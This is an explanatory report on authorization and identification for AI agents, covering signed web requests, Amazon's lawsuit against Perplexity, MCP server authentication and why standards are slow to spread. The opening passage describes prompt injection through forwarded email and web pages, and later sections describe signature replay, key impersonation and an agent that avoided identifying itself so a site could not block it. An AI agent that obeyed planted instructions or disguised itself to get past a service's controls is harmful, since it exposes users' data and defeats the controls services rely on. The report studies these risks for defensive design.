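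- Ruth might forward an email thread to the agent with a line of her own at the top. The planning model would then read the planted text as part of her instruction, unless the interface separates what she typed from what she quoted.
- A false date passes every check on format. Planted text can also steer the agent between steps that the plan already allows.
- The attacker may be a permitted recipient. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that where email is allowed at all, a planted instruction can send out data in a plausible message. Labels can limit the recipients, but they don't help if the attacker is already in the client's thread.

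Browser agents are the hardest case. A model often can't write the whole plan beforehand, because it has to see one page before it can choose the next click. Text typed into a web form also has no label. Ruth's agent provider could instead run the browser as a separate agent and give it only the city, the date, her name and a way to pay. A malicious page might still trick that agent into buying the wrong ticket, so the payment would need its own limit. But the page couldn't obtain the client's email, because the browser agent never had it.

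## Can a service identify or refuse an agent that uses its website?

The airline can hold Ruth's agent to one ticket under $600 only if the agent uses a token that carries those limits. If the agent opens the airline's website in a browser where Ruth is signed in, there is no consent screen, scope or price limit. The agent can do anything on the site that Ruth can, including spending her miles or canceling her family's holiday flights. The airline has no token to revoke, and although it can end the browser session, that signs Ruth out too.

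A US appeals court described a typical browser agent in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser.

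If Ruth used such an agent, the airline would see her cookie, her usual device and her home internet address. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultancy briefing for public services and businesses, warns that such an agent may be indistinguishable from the customer. A cloud browser is easier to spot because its requests come from a data center, but so do requests from many people on a company network or a VPN.

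The airline could look for signs of automation, such as forms that fill up unusually fast, but mistakes would turn away human customers. Suppose 2,000 of its 100,000 daily bookings come from agents. If the airline blocked everyone flagged by a detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, it would block 1,800 agents and 980 people a day and still miss 200 agents.

### How an agent signs a web request

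Agents have had few good ways to identify themselves to websites. Any program can copy another's user-agent string, the line of text that gives a browser's name and version. Lists of IP addresses are confusing when an agent provider rents its computers from a cloud company, and sharing a separate secret with every website is impractical.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a standard for signed requests. The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. For Ruth's purchase, the agent might sign the following, simplified here:

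```text
method:          POST
site:            airline-booking-service
path:            /bookings
content-digest:  fingerprint of the booking details
signature-agent: agent-provider
created:         1796488928
expires:         1796488988
keyid:           fingerprint of the signing key
tag:             web-bot-auth
```

1. The agent provider creates a private and a public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own web domain.
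2. The agent signs the details above with the private key. It sends the signature with the request, along with a list of the parts it covers and the provider's address.
3. The airline fetches the provider's public keys from that address, unless it has a recent copy.
4. The airline picks the key that matches "keyid" and checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The airline classes the request as verified, invalid or unverified, and applies its own rules. "Unverified" covers cases such as a provider whose key page is down, which isn't evidence of bad intent.

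In step 4, the airline has to look up the address and the key together. If it searched its stored keys by "keyid" alone, an attacker could sign with their own key, put a well-known provider's address in the request, and impersonate that provider.

The example is stricter than the draft requires. An agent can comply by signing little more than the website's name, the provider's address and the signature's creation and expiry times. Anyone who captured such a signature from a fare search could attach it to a purchase on the same site until it expired. The draft recommends, but does not require, that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The signature also doesn't cover the booking details unless the agent signs a fingerprint of them.

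The draft has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals a key, the provider can remove it from its page, but websites will still accept the key until they refresh their copies of the page. The draft's sample page lets websites keep a copy for a day.

### What does the signature prove?

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at the provider's address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that the signature is not evidence that the agent is harmless or has permission to act. A criminal can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly.

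Even so, the signature would help the airline when Ruth is signed in. Her cookie identifies her account and the signature identifies the agent provider, so the airline can record both. The airline could let the agent buy a ticket but not change her password, or block the agent without locking her out. The airline still wouldn't know whether she had approved the purchase.

On pages where nobody signs in, the airline would see only the provider. If one customer's agent made thousands of fare searches, the airline might have to slow down every customer of that provider. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server (*Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, 2026). *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites act on one account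 behind a shared agent. Like other agent identifiers, this ID should differ between sites to prevent tracking.

Meunier and Major warn against tying a signing key to one person for the same reason. That advice is hard to follow for an agent on Ruth's laptop, because a private key included in every customer's copy wouldn't stay secret. Each browser could have its own key, but that might identify Ruth. Alternatively, the provider's servers could sign each request, but the provider would then learn every page the browser asks for. The agenda for the working group's July meeting (IETF, 2026) included a separate proposal for authenticating bots anonymously.

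### Signatures for payments

Card networks have built on Web Bot Auth because a shop needs to know more about an agent that pays than about one that only browses. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, Visa approves agents and publishes their keys, so the airline could rely on Visa's checks instead of researching each provider. The agent's signature includes a tag showing whether it is browsing or paying, and a single-use number that prevents the reuse described above. The agent can also send signed information that helps the shop recognize the customer and take the payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses Web Bot Auth.

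These schemes show whether anyone has vetted the agent, which the basic signature does not. But Visa approves the agent in general, not a particular purchase, so the airline would still need Ruth's price limit from a mandate or a structured permission.

### Agents that don't sign

Signing is voluntary, and most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major point out that a missing signature isn't evidence that the sender is a machine, a person or someone trying to hide. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Rijo (2026) reports that Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent around October 12, but that few of them had a signature by the end of the month. A website that blocked all unsigned requests that list Muse as the sender would therefore block most of Muse's real requests.

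This is roughly what the airline could learn from each kind of access:

| How the agent connects | What the airline sees | Can it stop the agent without stopping Ruth? |
|---|---|---|
| API, with a token that names both | Ruth, her agent and the limits she approved | Yes |
| Browser that signs its requests | Ruth's session and the agent provider | Yes, as long as the agent keeps signing |
| Cloud browser that doesn't sign | Ruth's session, from a data center | Only by blocking data centers, which affects some people |
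| Browser on her laptop that doesn't sign | Ruth's session, from her usual device | Only by guessing |

*Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that browser makers and Cloudflare are also developing a protocol to verify legitimate visits by people and agents. If most people's browsers could prove that they were legitimate, a request without proof would look more suspicious. People with old or unusual browsers would have more trouble using websites, and an agent inside Ruth's browser might look legitimate because of her browser's proof.

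For now, a service that wants to protect itself from unidentified agents has to limit what any user can do. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. For instance, the airline could ask Ruth to confirm any purchase over $500. It should send the question to her phone, because an agent in her browser could click "Yes" on the website. The drawback is that the airline would also have to ask people who book for themselves.

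### Amazon sues Perplexity

Amazon went to court to try to keep Perplexity's agent out of its store. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed there, and it repeated this after the launch. Perplexity decided not to use a user-agent string that would have shown when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

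To win under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the case. Chesney reasoned that Perplexity had permission from customers, but not from Amazon, to enter the customers' accounts. Amazon had also spent well over $5,000, including the cost of many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block Comet.

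The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though its users had agreed to the messages.

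The injunction against Perplexity never took effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal. At the June 11 hearing, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding it, as Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reports. The panel vacated the injunction on August 4.

### Who "accesses" the website?

The panel decided that Perplexity probably doesn't access Amazon's computers. Following a 2021 Supreme Court decision, it took "access" to mean entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, and "whoever" covers people and companies. The panel considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, so either the user or Perplexity had to be the one entering. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, but they never communicate directly with Amazon's.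 Smith therefore concluded that the user enters the store, with the Assistant's help.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details. Amazon answered that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. The panel found no earlier case that settled the matter. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and focused on whether that access was authorized. In another case, a browser extension had only copied data that Facebook sent to its users, and the Assistant appeared to do more than that.

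The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts interpret ambiguous wording in the defendant's favor, which also counted against Amazon. Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in, and the panel thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that. The panel rejected the California claim for much the same reason, even though California may define "access" more broadly.

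This reasoning is weakest on the question of control. A company could arguably enter Amazon's systems by steering software on someone else's computer, just as a burglar who steers a robot through a window has entered the house as far as the owner is concerned. The panel partly conceded this by leaving open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to enter the systems itself.

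The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said that it had fixed any such problems and that the expert couldn't fully reproduce them.

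### What the ruling left undecided

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

In Amazon's case over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the panel ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under two laws, on the evidence so far, and said that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

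| Question | After the ruling |
|---|---|
| Does the provider of an agent like Comet "access" the website under the CFAA? | Probably not, on this evidence |
| Can a service ban agents in its terms for customers? | The ruling leaves its ability to do so intact |
| Can a service try to block agents technically? | The ruling doesn't forbid it |
| Must an agent identify itself? | Undecided |
| Is the provider liable for harm under other laws? | Undecided |
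| What if the browser runs on the provider's computers? | Undecided |

The last question matters for Ruth if she uses a cloud browser, because the agent provider's own computers would then connect to the airline. Perplexity won largely because its computers never connected to Amazon, so the ruling gives the provider of a cloud browser much less protection. A court could still decide that Ruth, rather than the provider, was accessing the airline's website.

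Contract terms can be hard to enforce in practice. Ruth agreed to the airline's terms when she opened her account, but her agent's provider may never have agreed to them. The airline might be able to close her account for using an agent, but it would first have to establish that she had used one, and it would lose a customer.

The lawsuit continues. In September, Amazon accused Perplexity in court of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If the accusation concerns how far the servers control the Assistant, it could change the answer on access, because the panel relied on the evidence it had. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents under this law, and the others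 don't have to follow it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### Security against the right to choose a helper

Amazon's best argument is that a service is responsible for accounts that other people's software can damage. A customer's account contains saved cards, addresses and past orders, and the agent sends screenshots of those pages to a company that Amazon didn't choose and can't inspect. A planted instruction on a product page might get the agent to buy the wrong thing, and the customer would probably ask Amazon for a refund. If the agent doesn't identify itself, Amazon can't warn its provider, block only that agent or tell a hijacked session from a normal purchase. The customer's consent doesn't remove these costs, because other customers help pay for refunds and fraud checks. Airlines have an interest too, and their US trade association, Airlines for America, filed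 a brief in the case.

Perplexity's best argument is that the account exists for the customer's use. If a customer may ask an assistant to book her flight, or let a browser fill in her card number, it is hard to see why a website should be able to block software that clicks for her. A person who can't easily use a mouse may depend on such software. The power to block it would also let a company exclude an agent that competes with its own products, whether or not the agent poses a security risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the laws. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) also supported Perplexity in a brief for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others.

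The user's side has the stronger argument that using an agent should not count as hacking, because a law with criminal penalties is a poor tool for deciding which software a customer may use on her own account. But Ruth can exercise her right to choose an agent without the agent pretending to be her. The agent could identify itself, and the airline could then require confirmation for risky actions and refuse agents that had caused harm.

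An agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would use the Assistant's user-agent string to refuse it, and a signature would make refusal more reliable. A rule that agents must identify themselves would therefore be fairer to users if services also had to give a security reason for refusing one. The panel did not decide whether agents must identify themselves or whether services must give such a reason.

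### Why a service might now offer a proper interface

Before August, a company could hope to keep agents out with a warning letter and the CFAA. Now, at least in the western states, it can't count on that for agents that run in the customer's own browser, which are also the hardest to detect. The airline may realistically have to choose between an agent that it can see and limit and one that looks like Ruth.

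This makes an API with proper permissions more attractive, since the airline could enforce Ruth's limits and stop her agent separately from her. If the agent used a browser, the airline would have to spend money guessing who was clicking and would still bear some of the cost of mistakes.

However, the ruling doesn't require the airline to build an interface, and Ruth's agent doesn't have to use one. If the API can search for flights but can't change a booking, the agent will go back to the website to change one. For agents to prefer the API, it would have to cover the tasks customers delegate and be more reliable than clicking through pages. The airline could also offer signed browser agents something in return, such as fewer tests to prove that the visitor is human.

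Some companies will still prefer to block agents and wait for the next ruling. They may have commercial reasons, and they may yet win under contract law or with better evidence. The case for an interface is strongest for companies that can't reliably detect the agents their customers already use, because they bear the risks of those agents without the controls an interface would provide.

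## Why has the industry not adopted one interface?

Companies have adopted MCP, the standard that connects agents to more tools, much faster than standards that would make agents visible. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. Twenty supported MCP, but only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests so that sites could verify where they came from. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses, while six used Chrome-like user-agent strings and residential or local IP addresses, as a human visitor's browser would. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation of whether the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

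The Index relies on public information, so some agents may disclose more than it records. It is also almost a year old, and Meta has since begun signing some of Muse's requests. But the gap between the 20 agents that support MCP and the one that signs its requests probably has more to do with who benefits. Supporting MCP immediately makes an agent more useful to its provider's customers. A signature mostly helps websites, including when they want to block the agent.

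### How MCP servers authenticate

A server can support MCP without using its access controls, which are optional. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems, sent each one an opening MCP message, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. About 41% of these let anyone use their tools without credentials. About half of the rest used OAuth, and the others used static tokens or API keys.

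Other studies looked at different groups of servers. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers the code of open-source servers, many of which may never have run on the public internet. Bloomberry (2026) counted servers that companies operate for outside users. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports tests of live servers, made by calling their tools. This is easier when a server is open, so the sample probably overrepresents open servers.

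| Study | Sample | Date | OAuth | Static keys or tokens | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Over 5,200 open-source servers | October 2025 | 8.5% | 53% | About 12% need no credentials |
| Bloomberry | 1,412 company-run servers | February 2026 | Not given | Not given | 38.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | May 2026 | 30.45% | 29.00% | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | July 2026 | 8.2% | Not given | Not given |

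The samples differ too much to show a trend, but none of them suggests that most MCP servers use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, although one let anybody search more than 5,000 customer records. They could fully test 119 of the servers that did use OAuth, and every one had at least one security flaw.

No single standard exists that developers could follow for everything. In their April 2026 review, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts, laws and guidelines, and found that none covers an agent's whole identity lifecycle, from issuing its credentials to checking what it did. They considered only workload identity ready for production, and it covers authentication but not authorization. They rated five "partial", including OAuth, MCP and AIMS. SAML, an older sign-in standard, failed because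 it assumes a person with a browser.

AIMS and MCP have both changed since April, but the situation is similar. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the industry has largely settled on MCP for access to tools and on Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed, for communication between agents. Identity and delegation still have many competing designs and no clear winner. Edwards, who runs two companies in this field, also compared companies' announcements with software downloads and development activity, and found that the most heavily announced standards were often not the most used.

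### Services that earn money from attention

Ruth would normally see offers for a better seat, travel insurance and a hotel before reaching the airline's checkout page, but her agent skips them. A company that earns most of its money from such offers, or from advertising, could lose more revenue if it builds a good interface for agents.

*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this argument. A superplatform is a company such as Google or Amazon that is the main gateway to other companies' information and products. It sells ads and prominent positions in its results, which are valuable only if people look at them. An agent that fetches the answer or buys the product directly takes away that audience.

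A superplatform's usual defenses against outside AI agents don't help much. It can build its own agent, but Amazon's only shops and Uber's only orders rides, so people will prefer one agent that does both. It can also restrict access to its API or charge high fees, but browser agents don't need the API. Lin and colleagues therefore predict that superplatforms will try to hinder outside agents, though the researchers don't endorse this.

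They also warn that agent providers may become gatekeepers themselves. If Ruth books all her travel through an agent, its provider decides which flights she sees and learns which ones she picks. Airlines might then pay the provider for a better position, as they now pay search engines. An airline that adopts a common interface could help a new middleman come between it and its customers.

This is a forecast based on incentives, and little market data supports it. Lin and colleagues point out that Google's share of searches fell below 90%, but the drop is small and agents may not have caused it. Amazon's behavior is better evidence, since it has blocked two rival companies' shopping agents. Chaffer notes in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* that Amazon also complained of having to pay to filter out ad views that Perplexity's agent generated with no human behind them.

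The argument is much weaker for services that people pay for directly. Ruth's employer pays for its mail service whether Ruth or her agent opens a message. The ten services that work with Claude's centrally managed MCP connections all sell subscriptions. This fits the argument, though it isn't a clean test because the feature targets employers. The airline is in between, because it would lose some sales of extras but still sell Ruth a seat.

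Where websites do earn money from users' attention, they and agent developers disagree about what a common interface should include. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but doesn't want to be obliged to grant them access. Perplexity wants its agent to have access without identifying itself. To adopt an interface that provides both identification and access, each company would have to give up its main source of leverage.

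### Each side waits for the other

Suppose it would cost the airline $1 million to accept tokens that name both Ruth and her agent. The tokens would save it $3 million in fraud and customer support, but only if the large agent providers use them. If the airline thinks there is a probability *p* that they will, its expected gain in millions of dollars is:

3*p* − 1

This is positive only if *p* is more than one third. If an agent provider faces similar costs and benefits, and each side thinks the other has a 20% chance of acting, neither will act, even though each would be $2 million better off if both did.

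There is some evidence that standards groups and companies wait for each other. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a June meeting of its OAuth group, where the chair wanted to see people willing to implement and deploy a proposal before the group spent time on it. That is a sensible way to handle too many proposals, but a company that wants to avoid building something twice will wait for the group to choose. Some companies do go first. At the same meeting, Hardt reported three deployments of AAuth and four more on the way.

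None of this shows that any particular airline or agent provider is waiting. The incentive to wait also didn't stop MCP from spreading. A developer who wrote an MCP server could use it with Claude right away, without persuading a whole industry to adopt the protocol, and each new server made MCP more attractive to the next AI application. A service gains much less from being early to accept delegated tokens.

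### Who pays, and who gets the blame?

If Ruth's agent sends a client's plans to a stranger, the client suffers most. The agent provider would have to pay for the records that explain the leak, and the mail service would have to pay for a way to cut the agent off within seconds. Both may lose customers if they handle a leak badly, but neither bears all the harm, so they will probably spend less on these safeguards than the client would like.

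The same thing happens with identification. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) points out that when agents don't disclose what they are, retailers have more difficulty detecting fraud and establishing who was responsible when something goes wrong. The agent provider saves some effort by not identifying its agent, but the retailer then has to guess. Staufer and colleagues found that workplace platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

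Responsibility is hard to assign because several companies contribute to one agent. One company may supply the model, another the software around it, and a third may choose the tools and write the instructions. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that no single entity in this chain bears clear responsibility. Each company can reasonably say that another is better placed to keep records.

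Clear records could also be used in court against the company that keeps them. Flanagan suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents, because if an agent exceeds its budget, somebody has to determine who should bear the loss. A company that expects to bear the loss may prefer a vague log. Uncertainty about who is liable makes this worse. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't determine who is responsible when an agent goes beyond what its user authorized.

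However, there is little direct evidence that companies avoid keeping records for this reason, and records can protect them too. If the airline can show that Ruth approved a $740 ticket, it has a good answer to her complaint. Card networks, which already have rules about who pays for a disputed purchase, were among the first to build on signed requests from agents. That suggests companies are more willing to keep evidence when they know how it will be treated in a dispute.

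### Private registries and overlapping drafts

Suppose a company has registered 400 agents in Microsoft's directory, each with an owner, a list of permissions and a review date. If no other product can read those entries, moving to Okta means entering them all again. A common format would save the company that work, but it would also make it easier for Microsoft's customers to leave.

Vendors see a market for products that control agents. *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026), by the research company Forrester, reports a February poll of 47 technology vendors, in which 92% had assigned a manager or team to controlling agents and 40% already had customers asking to buy such a product. But according to Forrester, every major vendor is building a slightly different product for the same need, and Microsoft's registry operates within Microsoft's own identity system.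 Otsuka and colleagues similarly found that products for agent identity use incompatible credentials and differ in which parties they trust.

Vendors may be building incompatible products because there is no standard to follow, not because they are resisting one. Forrester attributes the variety of protocols to their different purposes, and employees of Okta and Amazon are helping to write the shared drafts. Once a standard exists, customers will have better evidence of whether vendors are resisting it, because they can see which ones let them export their registers.

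Standards bodies currently have a backlog of proposals. Before the OAuth group's June meeting, George Fletcher, a participant, had Claude search for IETF drafts on agents and delegation. It found 32 from the previous six months. Seven dealt with delegation between parties, and several authors were using the abbreviation AIP for different proposals. Fletcher estimated that a person would have to follow about six working groups to understand everything, and worried that the same three people would end up doing all the work. Another participant complained that he saw many solutions but no agreement on the problem.

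The number 32 makes the conflict look worse than it is, because anyone can submit a draft. One that Fletcher had agreed to review contained nothing of substance. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication than you might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Different standards groups are also taking up some of the proposals. According to Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, AIMS is now with the IETF's WIMSE group, and Hardt's AAuth has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

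Some of the overlap between protocols is strategic. This summer, engineers from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face published Agentic Resource Discovery, a protocol that helps agents find services. Branscombe (2026) points out in *The protocol proliferation problem* that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find. An airline missing from the results could lose customers.

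### Old systems have no place for an agent

An airline's booking system may have a field for the customer but none for an agent. If the airline accepts a token that names both, it has to decide where to store the agent's name and pass it to the systems that handle refunds, loyalty points and fraud. Until it does, the system that checks the token can identify the agent, but those other systems can't.

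Companies fit agents into categories they already have, such as users, workloads or service accounts (accounts created for software). Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* argues that none of these categories fits. A service account, for example, often has a password that never expires and no person responsible for it.

Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity company WSO2, argues that extensions to OAuth, OpenID Connect and SCIM can solve most of this. Lombardo, an Amazon employee and co-author of AIMS, goes further in *Assembly Required*, arguing that the industry has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap because companies already use most of the necessary pieces. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, for example, let customers' software connect with short-lived workload credentials instead of permanent API keys.

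Lombardo acknowledges some missing pieces, such as a good way for a service to require a user's approval halfway through a task. The hardest problem is delegation across several companies, where services still have no shared way to check that each agent passed on less authority than it received. But Ruth's trip mostly needs simpler things. If Lombardo is right that these already exist, missing specifications can't be the main reason the airline doesn't offer them.

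### Lessons from OAuth and Do Not Track

In 2007, Google, Yahoo, AOL and others each had their own method for letting an outside app into a user's account. A small group of engineers combined the best features of these methods into OAuth 1.0. They revised it in 2009 to fix a flaw that could give an attacker access to someone else's account. Twitter stopped accepting passwords from apps in August 2010, so developers who wanted to reach its users had little choice but to use OAuth. OAuth 2.0 followed in 2012, after its lead editor, Eran Hammer, quit in protest at its compromises.

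OAuth spread despite these problems because a service could benefit from it without waiting for its rivals. Twitter got useful apps without its users having to give those apps their passwords, and it still decided which apps to accept, what each scope meant and when to cut an app off. Twitter and Google didn't have to agree on what "read" meant. That made OAuth easier to adopt, but it is also why Ruth's permissions mean different things at different services and why she has no single place to manage them.

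Do Not Track was technically much simpler. A browser added a short signal to each request, asking the website not to track the user. All the major browsers supported it by the end of 2012. But tracking made advertising more valuable, so many websites had a reason to ignore the signal. Advertisers and privacy advocates couldn't agree on what the signal required websites to do. When Microsoft decided to switch it on by default, advertising groups objected that it no longer represented the user's choice. The W3C closed its working group in January 2019 without a finished standard. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has since had more effect, mainly because California law requires many businesses to honor it.

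Like Do Not Track, some current standards depend on voluntary compliance. A robots.txt file lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that 94% of 12 million sites have one, but stresses that visitors don't have to obey it. Staufer and colleagues found that agents acting for a user often ignore the file. AI Preferences, a new IETF effort, will let publishers state whether AI companies may train on their content, but it includes no enforcement and no way to check whether a company complied.

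A common interface for agents would have some parts that resemble OAuth and others that resemble Do Not Track:

| Part of the interface | Who has to cooperate? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a ticket above Ruth's limit | The airline, which avoids a dispute | OAuth |
| Ending a token's access at the service that issued it | That service | OAuth |
| Identifying the agent to a website | The agent provider, though the site can restrict agents that don't | In between |
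| Acting on a "revoke" message from a company Ruth chose | Every service that receives it | Do Not Track |
| Deleting Ruth's data after the trip | Everyone who has a copy | Do Not Track |

The parts that resemble OAuth can spread one service at a time. The other parts need more than a clearer message, because a company that receives the message can understand it and still not act on it.

### Is it too early for one standard?

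Some people in the field see the competing designs as a good sign. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) argues that overlapping experiments are clarifying the requirements by showing that finding an agent, verifying its owner and authorizing it are separate jobs. Agent Community maintains one of the competing designs, so it has an interest in this view. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) also describes the protocols as layers that solve different problems, rather than as alternatives to one another.

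MCP's move from dynamic registration to web addresses as identifiers gives this view some support. The change would probably have taken much longer if governments or large customers had made dynamic registration compulsory. Even without that requirement, the old method has been hard to get rid of. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of 2,428 servers with OAuth still advertised dynamic registration. All 119 servers they tested offered it, and 96.6% of those had related flaws.

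Companies keep deploying agents while they wait for a better design, using static keys, shared accounts and browser sessions that become hard to remove. The case for waiting is strongest for delegation across long chains of agents, where engineers still disagree about the problem. It is much weaker for a token that names one user and one agent, which OAuth has supported since 2020.

### What a perfect specification would leave unsolved

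Suppose the standards bodies published a complete and secure specification tomorrow, and everyone agreed that it was the right one. Some of the obstacles would shrink, but others would hardly change:

| Obstacle | Mainly technical? | What would happen to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems can't represent an agent | Yes | It would fade over years, as companies updated or replaced them |
| Drafts overlap | Partly | It would largely disappear |
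| Each side waits for the other | No | Companies would no longer fear choosing the wrong design, but someone would still have to pay first |
| Vendors profit from private registries | No | Customers could ask for the common format, but vendors could add features that work only in their own products |
| Agents bypass ads and extras | No | It would remain |
| The company that pays isn't the one harmed | No | It would remain, though better records would make the harm easier to trace |
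| Nobody knows who is liable | No | It would remain until courts, laws or contracts settled it |

Ruth's work email mostly needs more engineering and time. Her employer pays for the mail service, wants control over agents, and can switch to another provider. The airline is a harder case. It could build much of the interface with existing standards, but it would have to spend money and lose some sales of extras. The work would also partly benefit an agent provider that might later charge the airline for access to its own customers.

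## Can governments, large customers or standards bodies bring about adoption?

A government or large customer could give the airline a reason to build the interface, without paying for it or requiring it, by persuading the airline that the large agent providers are more likely to use it. In the earlier example, the interface cost $1 million and saved $3 million, but only if those providers used it. An airline that puts the chance of that at 20% expects to lose $400,000. If it were persuaded that the chance was 50%, it would expect to gain $500,000.

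### The argument for leaving it mostly to companies

Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that companies have good reasons of their own to build most of what agents need. People prefer agents they can control, so agent providers will offer spending limits, previews and undo buttons. Website operators want to keep out spam without turning away customers, so they will look for ways to tell agents apart. Agents are also more useful if they can deal with one another, which gives their developers a reason to agree on protocols.

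The argument is weaker for risks that no single customer would pay to avoid. For example, if several businesses use the same agent to manage their stock, an attacker who plants one instruction on a supplier's website could hijack the agent at every one of them. Finance has had similar problems, and Chan points out that the US created its council for monitoring system-wide financial risks only after the 2008 crisis.

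The only task Chan finds that clearly requires governments is letting others check official IDs. If a business's agent presents a government ID to a supplier, the supplier needs something like the government's public key to verify it. Beyond that, Chan wants governments to monitor whether the infrastructure is secure, works equally well for all agents, and connects with rival systems. Consumer agencies could test new agents, for example. If the evidence shows that companies are failing, governments could regulate them, bring them together to write standards, or set up institutions to do the work. Chan is cautious about going further because governments may lack the technical skill, and people may not trust a system that could help the state watch them.

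### How well has the argument held up?

Companies built most of the infrastructure, including MCP and the signed requests that card networks use, but their controls work mainly inside their own products. Ruth's agent provider has a reason to offer her a pause button, because she might choose an agent that has one. She is unlikely to choose an airline for how quickly it revokes tokens, so the airline faces much less pressure from customers to improve this.

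Chan's encouraging example on security is HTTPS, the encryption that companies brought to most websites. However, browser makers helped by labeling unencrypted pages "not secure", which embarrassed website owners into switching. Makers of AI applications could put a similar label on MCP servers that let anyone in, as about 41% of the live servers in the May 2026 survey still did.

Amazon has its own shopping agent and has blocked those of Perplexity and Meta. This is the kind of case Chan wanted governments to watch for unequal treatment, though it doesn't prove favoritism, since Amazon's security concerns may be genuine.

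There is now evidence of interoperability problems with identity, though Chan wrote that there was none yet. Claude's centrally managed connections still worked with only one identity provider in November, and companies can't easily move their registers of agents between vendors. For access to tools, however, the industry settled on MCP without a government's help.

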